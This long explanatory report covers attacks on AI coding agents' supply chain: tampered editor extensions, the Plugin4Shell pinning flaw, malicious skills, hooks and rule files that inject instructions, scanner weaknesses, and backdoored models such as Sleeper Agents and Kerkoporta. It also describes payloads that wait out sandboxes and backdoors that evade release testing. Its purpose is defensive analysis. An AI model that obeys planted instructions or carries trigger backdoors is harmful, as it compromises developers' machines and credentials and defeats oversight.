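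Sharma argues that checking the publisher's name does not help when the publisher is real, and that monitoring software should take only seconds to catch a coding extension planting SSH keys. The altered build was available for 11 hours, so any monitoring its first victims had did not get it removed that quickly. A marketplace scan might not have helped either, because Cursor's checks would have examined only Anthropic's build if the attacker replaced the file afterward.

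### The same extension name in different marketplaces

The initial confusion about the marketplace was understandable because developers using Cursor depend on two services, Cursor's own marketplace and Open VSX. Microsoft's terms restrict its marketplace to Microsoft's own products, so Cursor and Windsurf cannot use it, even though both are built from VS Code's open-source code. Open VSX became the default source for Cursor's marketplace in June 2025, according to SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft*. An attacker who controls Cursor's marketplace can therefore deliver a malicious package while the copy on Open VSX stays clean.

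Cursor may install a different file from the one a company approved in Microsoft's marketplace, even if the extension's name and version number are the same. Comparing Cursor's copy of the Claude Code extension with Anthropic's build of the same version for the same operating system would have revealed the 66 added lines. A company could also record the hash, or fingerprint, of the file it reviewed and reject any file whose hash differs.

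The catalogues also differ in who owns a name. Cursor, Windsurf and Google's Antigravity inherited VS Code's list of recommended extensions, some of which did not exist on Open VSX. Anyone could have claimed those missing names and published malware that the editors would then recommend. The Hacker News reports that researchers at the security company Koi claimed several with harmless placeholders to keep attackers from taking them. At least 500 people installed the placeholder for a PostgreSQL database extension, though it did nothing useful. Cursor, Windsurf and Google fixed their recommendations after Koi reported the problem, and the Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, tightened its controls.

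*Flawed extension scanning*, a post on Cursor's forum, describes what looks like a real case. The user had an extension called vscode-checkpoints in an older VS Code installation. When Cursor carried the user's extensions over, it installed a different extension published on Open VSX under the same name. The user analysed the replacement's scrambled code, partly with a language model's help, and concluded that it sent data to an outside website. This is one person's unconfirmed account, but it shows how a developer could receive a stranger's code without choosing a new extension.

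Fake extensions can also succeed under slightly different names. SC Media reports that Kaspersky investigated the case of a developer who lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a fake "Solidity Language" extension from Open VSX. It copied the description and logo of a genuine extension for Solidity, a language for writing blockchain programs, but had none of its features. In searches for "solidity", the fake ranked fourth and the original eighth, even though the original had more downloads. The fake may have ranked higher because it was updated more recently. After Open VSX removed it, another fake appeared whose publisher's name replaced a lowercase L with a capital I, which looks identical in Cursor's font.

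The developer in that case could in principle have noticed the wrong publisher. Users of the altered Claude Code extension had no such clue because they had chosen the right extension from the right publisher.

### Extensions that turn malicious after publication

An attacker can also publish a harmless extension, wait for people to install it and then use an update to deliver malware. The operators of GlassWorm, a malware campaign against editor extensions, did this on Open VSX in early 2026. Socket reported that some of their extensions looked harmless at first and later received an update that named another, malicious extension as a dependency. The editor installs such dependencies automatically, so the first extension never had to contain the malware.

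A reviewer would have been right to approve the original version, but that approval is no evidence that the next one is safe. The next version may come from the same publisher with different intentions, from an attacker who has taken over the account, or from someone who has bought the extension.

Reviewing every update would catch more, but a reviewer who reads only the extension's own code could still approve one of these GlassWorm updates, because the only visible change was a new entry in the list of dependencies. The reviewer would also have to read the newly listed extension, and check both again whenever either changed. Even that would miss a payload that the extension downloads only after installation, as the altered Nx Console did.

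A developer can turn off automatic updates and stay on a version that someone has reviewed. This keeps out later malicious versions but also delays security fixes until the developer installs them by hand. Staying on a reviewed version works only if the version number always refers to the same file, which was not true of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace.

### What pinning is supposed to guarantee

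Developers try to solve the same problem in build workflows and agent plugins by pinning, but the protection depends on what they pin to. The security blog pipebreach recommends pinning to a commit hash rather than a version tag. Someone can move a tag to a different commit, as apparently happened in the attack on Amazon Q, but a commit hash depends on the commit's contents, so changing a file changes the hash. The blog also suggests checking whether a tag points to commits outside the main branch's history.

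But a hash identifies a commit without showing who wrote it. The malicious TanStack packages, for example, pointed to an exact commit that the attacker had written. Someone still has to confirm that the pinned commit belongs to the project and is safe.

The software that fetches the commit must also confirm that it received the right one. Cline's nightly workflow lacked a comparable check on the files it restored from its cache.

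### Plugin4Shell

Marketplaces for agent plugins can pin each plugin to the commit they reviewed. When a developer installs the plugin, the agent uses Git, the version-control program, to request that commit. AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the commit without checking which one they received, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*.

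In Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, the flaw came from Git allowing branch names that look exactly like commit hashes. Someone who controls a plugin's repository could use the approved hash as the name of a branch containing different code. The agent would request the approved commit but receive and load the code on the branch, while its records still showed the correct pin. Gemini CLI fetched plugins differently but had the same weakness.

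An agent can prevent this by getting the hash of the checked-out commit from Git and loading the plugin only if that hash matches the pin. An attacker who can choose a branch's name still cannot easily give altered files the hash of the approved ones.

Automatic updates made the flaw more serious. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and fetch the code again whenever the marketplace moves the pin to a newer commit. An attacker could therefore submit a harmless new version, wait for the marketplace to approve it, and have the agents load different code. Developers who had installed the plugin months earlier would receive the malicious code without doing anything, which is why AIR calls the attack "zero-click". The attacker would still need the marketplace to accept an update, but updates are routine for any plugin under active development.

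AIR calls Plugin4Shell "the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem". This is hard to reconcile with the flaw in Cline's triage agent, which Khan had published seven months earlier. AIR's more useful point is that the victim could have followed the recommended procedure exactly, by choosing a trusted marketplace and a plugin that the marketplace had reviewed and pinned.

### How an attacker would get control of a plugin

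Only someone who can change the plugin's repository can exploit the flaw. An attacker can gain that access by writing a useful plugin and waiting for people to adopt it, one of two ways AIR describes. GlassWorm's operators did the same with extensions. AIR says a plugin it built for earlier research spread to more than 26,000 agents before it was withdrawn.

The other way is to take over a repository that already has users. AIR calls this SkillJacking, and says it found 925 skills in active use that had been hijacked from their original maintainers and reached 134,000 agents. These are AIR's own figures, and they don't measure exposure to Plugin4Shell, because although a skill can be part of a plugin, developers also install skills separately, with no pin to bypass. The figures also don't show how many of the 925 skills were used to cause harm.

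AIR considers the whole chain proven because it has evidence of takeovers and working demonstrations of the pinning flaw against all four agents. This is good evidence that an attacker could have combined a takeover with the flaw, but it doesn't show that anyone did.

### The vendors' responses

AIR found the flaw in May 2026, told the vendors in June, and published its findings in September. By then, the vendors had responded in very different ways.

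| Agent | Vendor's response | What this means for users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.179 | Updating the agent removes it |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.146.0 | Updating the agent removes it |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had not released a fix | The risk depends largely on where a plugin's code is hosted |
| Gemini CLI | Google retired the product without fixing it | Existing installations remain vulnerable |

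GitHub rejects branch names that look like full commit hashes, so an attacker could not use the branch-name trick against Claude Code, Codex or Copilot through a plugin stored there. Bitbucket and servers that organisations run themselves allow such names. AIR describes everyone who installs marketplace plugins as exposed, which is therefore too broad for these three agents. Until Microsoft releases a fix, a company could reduce the risk by allowing only Copilot plugins whose code is on GitHub. The same restriction might not protect Gemini CLI, which has a different version of the flaw.

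Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to Antigravity, its newer agent, which does not use the same plugin pinning. Antigravity therefore cannot have this flaw, but leaving out pins does not protect users from a plugin that changes after review.

AIR argues that no marketplace can guarantee protection on its own, because the missing check belongs in the agent. It also says that companies using AIR's marketplace and filter were not affected. Both claims could be true if AIR's products keep malicious plugins from reaching the agent, but AIR has a commercial interest in the second. For Claude Code and Codex, updating the agent is the simpler fix.

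## Skills, instruction files and hooks: measured exposure and how well scanners find malicious ones

A coding agent follows instructions in text files that belong to a project or a skill, and a few lines in one of them can be enough to run a program on the developer's machine. Developers often adopt these files without review, so an attacker doesn't always need a flaw such as Plugin4Shell to get past a reviewer. Researchers have measured how often agent configuration files leave projects exposed, how many published skills are malicious, and how many of the malicious ones scanners catch.

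### From a text file to a running command

An attacker can plant an instruction in a skill or a project's rule file and rely on the agent to follow it.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, wrote 314 malicious instructions and put them in rule files for five real codebases. They then gave Cursor and GitHub Copilot ordinary programming tasks and recorded which commands the assistants ran. The attacks succeeded between 41% and 84% of the time. The tests used 2025 versions of both products with models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so current success rates may be quite different.

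The experiment also showed that an agent can work out the details missing from a vague instruction. When told to find cloud credentials, one assistant began by searching the entire disk, then narrowed the search to the user's home folder because the full search was slow. Turning off the assistant's terminal access did not fully prevent the attacks, because an instruction could still make it write the harmful operation into source code that the developer would later run.

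The client (the program that connects the model to its tools) runs a hook's command itself, so the attacker doesn't need to get the model to run it. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a real skill called project-init whose setup script added a hook to Claude Code's settings. Every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the developer never used the skill again.

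Deleting a malicious skill may not remove all of its instructions. Li and colleagues point out that a skill can also write to instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads as standing guidance. The agent cannot tell whether the developer or a skill wrote a given line.

An MCP server declaration can also make the client run a command. The declaration names a program, which the client starts so that the agent can use its tools. A malicious program can do damage as soon as it starts, even if the agent never calls one of those tools.

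### The Amazon Q flaw of 2026

In April 2026, Wiz found that Amazon's coding extension would start servers declared by whatever project the developer had open (CVE-2026-12957). An attacker only needed to get a developer to open a repository, for example as a coding test in a fake job interview. The flaw was in the genuine extension and is unrelated to the malicious version from July 2025.

Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* describes an attack in which the attacker puts a declaration file in the repository folder where Amazon Q looks for its settings. When a developer downloads the repository, opens it in VS Code and activates Amazon Q, the extension reads the file and starts the program named in it. That program inherits the developer's environment variables, which often include AWS keys and other access tokens, and can also reach the service that holds the developer's SSH keys.

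In Wiz's demonstration, the declared "server" was a command that looked up the developer's current AWS login and sent the result to an outside address. The command only identified the account, but an attacker could have used the same access to steal the credentials.

Wiz and AWS disagree about what the developer had to do for the attack to work. Wiz writes that Amazon Q started the servers without asking or checking whether the developer trusted the folder. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), the attack works only if the user trusts the workspace when prompted. The Hacker News (2026), which gives the flaw's severity as 8.5 out of 10, also includes this requirement. Requiring trust would have stopped some attacks, but developers routinely trust a folder so they can work in it, and trusting it does not show them the command that a declaration will run.

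Amazon released a fix on May 12, 22 days after Wiz reported the flaw, and most installations received it automatically. Amazon Q now asks for consent before it starts a server that a project declares, so developers can inspect the command first. The prompt won't help developers who approve every request. Wiz also recommends that clients pass on only the environment variables a server needs, which would limit the damage from a careless approval.

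AWS's bulletin covers another flaw, in which a link inside the project could lead to files outside the folder the user had trusted. Version 1.65.0 of the component that the extension relies on fixed CVE-2026-12957, but fixing both flaws requires version 1.69.0 or later. Wiz lists similar problems in Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf, so Amazon's mistake was not unusual.

### Risky declarations in 3,171 repositories

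*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examines how often public projects contain configuration that could make such attacks easier. It analyses September 2026 scans of 3,171 GitHub repositories. Of these, 2,660 were "setups" that combined at least two kinds of agent component, such as skills and MCP declarations, and the other 511 were collections of skills.

The sample leans towards projects that advertise their use of agents. The researchers searched GitHub topics, project descriptions, curated lists and plugin marketplaces, and found 9,295 candidates. They dropped 3,065 with no agent component, 1,633 with only instruction files, and 1,322 with just one type of component and fewer than five skills. They also removed duplicates, projects whose scans failed, and others in a later cleanup. Their percentages therefore describe projects with a fairly elaborate agent configuration,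 not all projects on GitHub.

The scanner applied fixed rules to the files without running anything. The researchers started with 31 rules and kept the six that produced enough consistent findings. Three of these concerned security:

- 260 setups (9.8%) declared an MCP server's package without specifying its version.
- 101 setups (3.8%) contained a skill that asked for broad advance approval to use tools.
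- 67 setups (2.5%) had settings that let the agent run any shell command, or a program such as Python that can execute arbitrary code.

In total, 409 of the 2,660 setups (15.4%) had at least one of these problems, and some had more than one. Among the 1,063 setups that contained any MCP configuration, the share with an unpinned package was much higher, at 24.5%.

If a declaration doesn't pin a version, a developer may receive a malicious new version of the package the next time the client fetches the server. Broad approvals let an agent that has read a planted instruction act on it without asking, although they don't bring in malicious code themselves.

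The researchers also corrected their own count. Their scanner had treated permission to run any `find` command as permission to run any program, because `find`, a tool for locating files, can start other programs. A second program they wrote to check the scanner made the same assumption. According to Claude Code's documentation, however, the permission does not cover that use of `find`. The correction removed 62 findings and lowered the number of setups flagged by the six rules, before a further review of context, from 503 to 488. The change was small, but the shared error shows that agreement between two tools written by the same team is weak confirmation.

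Kapner and colleagues measured only declarations. They did not test whether anyone had exploited a repository, whether a client would load the files, or whether a sandbox would have contained the damage. Some developers may have deliberately granted broad permissions on an isolated machine. An exploratory rule that looked for credentials being sent to the network flagged six repositories, but none was leaking anything, and five were using a key with the service that had issued it. The study did not estimate how many risky declarations the rules missed.

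### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

Estimates of the share of unsafe skills in marketplaces vary widely, largely because some surveys count vulnerable skills and others count malicious ones. A vulnerable skill contains something an attacker could exploit or a pattern that could cause harm, while a malicious skill is one its author meant to do harm.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the most widely repeated figure, that 26.1% of skills matched at least one of 14 patterns, ranging from hidden instructions and credential theft to unpinned dependencies and excessive permissions. In December 2025 the researchers collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. After removing duplicates and unsuitable entries, they analysed 31,132, of which 8,126 matched. They write that their method cannot reliably separate malice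 from carelessness. For example, it flagged 67.4% of security-testing skills, partly because their legitimate work resembles an attack.

Yi Liu and colleagues classed 5.2% of skills as high severity and considered their patterns strongly suggestive of malicious intent. A later study of the same two marketplaces, also led by Liu, suggests that very few such skills are demonstrably malicious. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted a skill as malicious only if it showed behaviour such as credential theft or hidden functionality and its implementation indicated deliberate abuse.

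The researchers began with 98,380 skills in January 2026. Pattern matching and a language model flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran these in isolated containers with fake credentials, and 762 did something suspicious during the runs. Two researchers then examined the logs and code of each and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. One attacker was responsible for more than half of the 157. The marketplaces removed all of them after the researchers reported them.

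The 0.16% is best read as a minimum, because the researchers did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern, and a malicious skill among the candidates could have shown no malicious behavior during its test. Still, missed cases alone can't explain so large a gap between 26.1% and 0.16%. Most of the skills in the 26.1% are probably just carelessly written or powerful.

The proportion also varies by marketplace and over time. Guo and colleagues cite a Snyk scan that confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills on ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw. Li and colleagues report that in February 2026, researchers attributed at least 1,184 malicious ClawHub skills to twelve accounts. A single campaign can therefore change a marketplace's percentage considerably.

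The number of malicious skills also does not measure how many people installed them. In July 2026, one malicious skill on another marketplace, skills.sh, was installed more than 1.7 million times. It collected cloud credentials, SSH keys and package-manager tokens from developers' machines and build systems. The hosting platforms removed the listings and repositories within twelve hours of being told, but copies remained on users' machines and in other repositories because the skill format has no way to recall them.

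### Scanners that disagree

Marketplaces increasingly show scan results next to a skill, but different scanners often give different results. *After the Party* (2026) compares three scanners on ClawHub: a language model, a static scanner, and VirusTotal, Google's service that checks files with many antivirus engines. All three gave a result for 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these, but all three flagged only 446.

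The scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) compares VirusTotal with SkillSpector, NVIDIA's scanner for skills. Skills that only VirusTotal flagged mostly had risky code, such as scripts that download and run other scripts. Those that only SkillSpector flagged more often had overly broad instructions or unclear permissions. *Context Matters* (2026) therefore treats scanner results as alerts rather than proof of malice.

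Scanners can also flag safeguards as threats. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) found that 23% to 29% of the flags from the scanners it tested were on instructions that made the agent more careful, except for Cisco's scanner with language-model assistance, where the share was 13%. For example, SkillSpector's rule against excessive autonomy flagged an instruction not to approve actions automatically.

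### How MalSkillBench established which skills were malicious

To tell which scanner is right, researchers need a set of skills whose status they already know. MalSkillBench contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 presumed to be benign. Of the malicious ones, 703 came from public sources, 27 from the test files of existing scanners, and 3,214 from a language model, used to cover types of attack that are rare in practice.

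The researchers tested each generated skill by installing it for OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, inside a container. They gave the agent a task that matched the skill's advertised purpose and recorded its text output, network connections, the files it touched and the programs it started. Each skill came with a list of the harmful behaviours it was meant to produce. A program compared the records with this list, and a second language model judged whether the behaviour had occurred. A skill entered the benchmark if either method confirmed at least one listed behaviour. Rejected skills went back for revision up to three times.

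Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. Skills with malicious code passed 94.5% of the time, compared with 75.8% for those that relied only on written instructions. Two researchers reviewed a sample of 300 accepted skills and agreed with every label.

This check is stronger for code than for instructions. A connection to the attacker's address leaves a definite record, but a change in the agent's goals may show only in what it writes, so the result depends on the model judging that text. The researchers also accepted skills when the agent noticed the planted instruction and refused it, so some instruction-based samples contain a recognisable attack that did not work on the tested agent.

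Two researchers checked only the 703 skills from public sources, reading their code and instructions to confirm that they were malicious. The skills labelled benign were the most downloaded ones that had passed ClawHub's screening. If that screening missed a malicious skill, the benchmark would count a scanner's correct warning about it as a false alarm.

### What the scanners caught and missed

Guo and colleagues ran nine scanning tools on the benchmark, testing two of them with and without a language model. The results below include the most effective scanners and some of the most cautious.

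| Scanner | Malicious skills caught (of 3,944) | Malicious skills missed | False alarms (of 4,000 benign skills) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 64 | 937 |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 287 | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 86.6% | 527 | 620 |
| Cisco, fixed rules only | 35.6% | 2,541 | 384 |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 2,814 | 82 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 3,093 | 4 |

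Scanners that used a language model caught far more malicious skills than other scanners because they could compare a skill's instructions with its code and stated purpose. They also raised more false alarms, since many legitimate skills install programs, run shell commands or request access tokens.

Sentry's scanner caught 3,880 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 937 benign ones, so 80.5% of its alerts were correct. But almost half of the skills in the benchmark are malicious, a much higher proportion than in a marketplace. A marketplace of 100,000 skills would have about 160 malicious ones at roughly the rate that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed. With the same error rates, the scanner would catch about 157 of them and wrongly flag about 23,400 benign skills, so only about one alert in 150 would be correct.

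A real marketplace might get better results, either because the benchmark's benign skills are popular ones that may be more complex than most, or because more than 0.16% of the marketplace's skills are malicious. Even so, a marketplace could hardly block everything such a scanner flags. It could use the scanner to choose skills for closer inspection, but someone would have to inspect them.

VirusTotal raised only four false alarms and, despite its poor overall result, caught 87.9% of the 703 malicious skills from public sources. Most of those skills told the user or agent to install malware disguised as a prerequisite, which antivirus engines are good at recognising. Two accounts had published 81% of the 703. VirusTotal could be useful against campaigns like these, but it caught only 9.1% of the publicly collected skills that stole credentials. The four false alarms may also understate how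 often it raises them, because the benign skills had already passed screening by ClawHub, which displays VirusTotal's results.

Malicious instructions were harder for most scanners to find than malicious code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of skills with injected code but 74.8% of those that relied on instructions. Cisco's rules alone caught 46.9% and 18.7%, respectively. Sentry's full scanner still caught 97.6% of the instruction-based skills, so the results do not support the claim in MalSkillBench's abstract that even the strongest scanner "collapses" on such attacks.

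Tools built for related problems were not good substitutes. GuardDog, a scanner for malicious packages, caught only 15.4% of the malicious skills. Attention Tracker, a prompt-injection detector, caught all of them but also flagged every benign skill. Requiring two tools to agree before flagging a skill reduced false alarms but usually let many more attacks through.

A scanner's score depends heavily on the test. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports an F1 score above 0.98 for AI-Infra-Guard when it used the strongest language models, on a benchmark released in the same paper. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of malicious skills that a scanner catches and the share of its alerts that are correct. In MalSkillBench, the same scanner scored 0.856 with a smaller model. The two benchmarks also select skills differently, and MalSkillBench uses a stricter scoring method, so the model may explain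 only part of the difference.

### What a sandbox run adds, and what can wait it out

Attackers can evade static scanners by disguising the malicious part of a skill without changing what it does. Running the skill provides evidence of its behavior. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this evidence helps detection, using 80 malicious and 60 benign skills.

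An agent tried out each skill in a sandbox that blocked dangerous actions but recorded the attempts. A language model then decided whether the skill was malicious. When the model saw only the skill's contents, its F1 score was 0.70. Adding the sandbox evidence raised this to 0.85, and then adding results from a static scanner raised it to 0.89. The complete system caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged five of the 60 benign ones.

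Cisco's scanner with a language model also caught 85% of the malicious skills but wrongly flagged 40 benign ones. This comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the sandbox, because the two systems also differed in other ways. The sample is also small, so with five false alarms among 60 skills, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 18%. The increase from 0.70 to 0.85 is better evidence that running a skill helps, since the same language model made the decision each time.

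A clean sandbox run is much weaker evidence than a suspicious one. Truong-Le and colleagues note that the agent in their sandbox chose which actions to try, so it could miss the harmful part of a skill or find it only on another attempt. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran each suspicious skill three to five times with different inputs, but stopped each container after 60 seconds. A skill set to wait two minutes before doing harm would have passed unless something else revealed it.

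A skill that activated only on a particular date or when it found a publishing credential could also pass, as Amazon Q's altered packaging script passed ordinary tests. *Evasive Intelligence* (2026) describes malware that hides its behaviour when it detects a sandbox, and the attacker designed the Nx Console payload to do the same.

MalSkillBench probably contains few generated skills that are stage-gated. To be accepted, a skill had to produce at least one listed behaviour, or an attack the agent recognised, during a single session of up to six minutes. A skill that waited for a release build would normally have failed this test. The scanners' high scores are therefore weak evidence of how well they would find stage-gated skills.

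A skill can also become dangerous after a scan. Researchers at SafeDep, a security company, demonstrated this with a skill whose script used an unpinned Python package. The package could be harmless, or not exist, when someone reviewed the skill. If the attacker later published a malicious version, the script would install it the next time it ran. Pinning the package would prevent this.

Pinning would not have stopped AIR's experiment that reached more than 26,000 agents. According to Li and colleagues, the skill's files contained nothing malicious but directed the agent to a documentation page that AIR controlled. AIR put the payload on that page after the skill had passed review, and every scanner it tried had found nothing. Because the payload was outside the skill's files, their fingerprint would not have changed. AIR also scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822 refer agents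 to at least one outside source of instructions that could change in the same way. Most of those links may be harmless, but a reviewer who approves such a skill has not seen everything the agent will read.

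## Experiments with models trained to misbehave on a trigger

The attacks described so far changed the files around a coding agent, such as extensions, skills and caches, but not its model. Developers can also download open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights, the large tables of numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone can train a copy further and share the result. An attacker could use that training to add a backdoor, so that the model works normally until a trigger appears in its input.

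Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes a backdoor trained into a model from ordinary malware hidden in the model's files, which malware scanners can look for. A model with a trained-in backdoor contains no malicious program, and a reviewer can't read its weights like source code.

### Secure code in one year, vulnerable code in another

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt stated one year and vulnerable code when it stated another. A developer who tested such a model before the trigger year would see only secure code.

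According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour also survived attempts to make the model safe through training on good examples, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. In some cases adversarial training made matters worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor.

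These models only produced text, which a person could still check before using. Later experiments gave backdoored models access to tools. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor would also work in the coding agents developers now use, which take many steps and run commands themselves.

### Kerkoporta: a backdoor that runs commands

In this experiment, the attacker takes an open-weight model, adds a backdoor and publishes the result as an improved version. The attacker has no control over who downloads the model or which agent program they use with it. The trigger reaches the model through the project it is working on, for example in a file name or a comment, so the developer never has to type it.

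The researchers used two models small enough to run on ordinary hardware, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. They trained each on a mixture of normal and malicious examples, then on ordinary programming tasks to restore lost ability. Depending on the version, the trigger made the model delete the project folder, install a hidden program that reported the user's commands, or open the machine to remote control.

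Syros and colleagues measured two rates:

- The attack success rate is the share of runs with the trigger in which the model issues the malicious command and the command has its intended effect.
- The false-trigger rate is the share of runs without the trigger in which the model issues the malicious command anyway.

The researchers tested the models on five open-source projects that had not appeared in training, with 20 runs per project with the trigger and 20 without it. After the smaller model's second round of training, the attack worked in 96.2% of the Claude Code runs in which the agent encountered the trigger. Before that round, the smaller model encountered the trigger in 90 of 100 runs, and the attack worked in 85 of those 90.

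The backdoor also worked, though less reliably, in two agent programs that were not used to produce the training examples. In Pi, an open-source agent, it succeeded 74% of the time with the smaller model and 77% with the larger one. In Codex, the rates were 37% and 63%. Codex uses a different command format, which probably explains much of the drop there.

The models rarely misbehaved without the trigger. In the main tests, only one version did, a larger model that opened the machine to remote control in 5 of 100 runs without the trigger, all in the same project.

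The effect on ordinary work was mixed. The table shows average scores, in per cent, on two sets of programming tasks.

| Model and test | Original model | With the backdoor | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0 | 24.1 | 35.6 |
| 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9 | 38.1 | 40.9 |
| 9B, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| 9B, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3 | 47.4 | 47.3 |

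Syros and colleagues write that a backdoored model can outperform the original, which would give people a reason to download it. In these scores, only the smaller model did so, and only on one test. The comparison is also uneven because the original model didn't get the extra training. The larger model recovered little or nothing, though the researchers attribute much of its remaining loss to runs that exceeded the time limit. Without those runs, it beat the original on TerminalBench-Lite and came within about a point of it on SWE-bench Verified. A user who had never tested the original would have no reason to suspect either model.

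The attack was harder to build than a backdoor in a chatbot. With half as many malicious examples, success in the unfamiliar projects fell to between 33% and 63%, although it stayed above 85% on tasks like those in training. The successful models also mentioned the trigger in their reasoning, the notes a model writes before it acts. When the researchers left such notes out of the training examples, success in unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less. Monitoring the reasoning could therefore have caught this version of the attack, but it may not catch later ones, since the paper cites other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked entirely harmless.

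In another version of the backdoor, which is more relevant to release testing, models were trained to misbehave only if the trigger was present and the agent program also offered a particular Claude Code tool. When both conditions were met, the attack succeeded in 63% of runs with the smaller model and 95% with the larger one. It never succeeded without the tool or in Pi. A company that tested the model in Pi and then used it in Claude Code could have included the exact trigger in every test and never seen the model respond to it.

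### How many tests it takes to reveal a trigger

Testers usually don't know the trigger, so their runs don't include it. If each run still activates the backdoor with probability p, independently of the others, and someone notices every activation, then n runs reveal the backdoor with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the model misfires once in a thousand runs without the trigger, 500 such runs have about a 39% chance of revealing the backdoor. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 runs. If the model never misfires, no number of runs without the trigger will reveal the backdoor.

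A measured false-trigger rate of zero doesn't establish that the true rate is zero. Most of the zeros in Kerkoporta are each based on 100 runs without the trigger, and a model that misfires in 1% of such runs has a 37% chance of completing 100 of them without misfiring.

The chances improve if some test runs contain the trigger. Let q be the probability that a run contains it, and s the attack success rate when it does. A single run then reveals the backdoor with probability r = qs + (1 − q)p, and n runs do so with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. These are illustrative results for 500 runs:

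| Share of runs with the trigger (q) | Success with the trigger (s) | Misfires without it (p) | Chance of revealing the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 95% | 0.1% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 0 | 38% |
| 1% | 95% | 0 | 99% |
| 1% | 37% | 0 | 84% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row describes a backdoor tied to a different agent program from the one in the tests.

Testers can therefore gain more by varying the conditions than by repeating the same run. They are very unlikely to guess a secret string that an attacker invented, but they can include possible triggers, such as a year, a build job's name or a particular agent program, in some of the tests. *Evasive Intelligence* recommends running the same tasks in several versions of the agent's environment and reporting the worst result. It also recommends connecting the agent to realistic services while blocking irreversible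 actions, and repeating the tests at unpredictable times after deployment.

The calculation assumes that a tester recognises the harmful behaviour. That is reasonable when the model deletes a folder but much less so when it writes insecure code, because models also do that by mistake. A tester can't identify a backdoor from one vulnerable program and has to compare how often the flaws occur with and without the suspected trigger.

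### Insecure code without a known backdoor

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when its instructions contained no additional details. The figure rose to 27.2% when the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, although the location was irrelevant to the programming task.

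CrowdStrike gave the model 50 tasks, each with 121 combinations of such details, including one with none, and ran each prompt five times. Each combination therefore produced 250 responses, so 27.2% represents 68 responses. With so many combinations, chance could produce one gap of this size. The stronger evidence is that several politically sensitive subjects, including Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet, led to significantly less secure code.

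Another language model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of a sample of 85 responses. Its errors could explain the gap only if they were more common for the politically sensitive prompts.

CrowdStrike did not show that anyone had planted a backdoor, and considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line may have taught it to associate these subjects with negative qualities, which then affected its code, but says it lacks the information to confirm this. The effect was also much weaker than in Kerkoporta, where the behaviour almost never occurred without the trigger and usually occurred with it.

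Normally trained code models can also have trigger-like weaknesses. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for these weaknesses across 44 combinations of model, task and target answer, and found that they were common. For example, a model that searches for defects might learn that a certain variable name usually appears in safe code, and then pass faulty code that contains it. Chen and colleagues trace some of these weaknesses to biased training data. The weaknesses were less effective than planted backdoors but harder to distinguish from normal behaviour. A trigger that changes a model's answers is therefore not proof of an attack, although an attacker who finds one can still exploit it.

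### Finding a backdoor in the weights

Since tests are likely to miss a well-chosen trigger, researchers have tried to recover triggers from the model itself. Microsoft's scanner uses three signs of a backdoor:

- The model pays attention to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt.
- It tends to reproduce pieces of the data that the attacker trained it on, sometimes including the trigger.
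- Part of the trigger is often enough to activate it, so a scanner doesn't have to find the exact wording.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reported few false alarms. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model that is available only as an online service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and less well when a backdoor produces varied insecure code.

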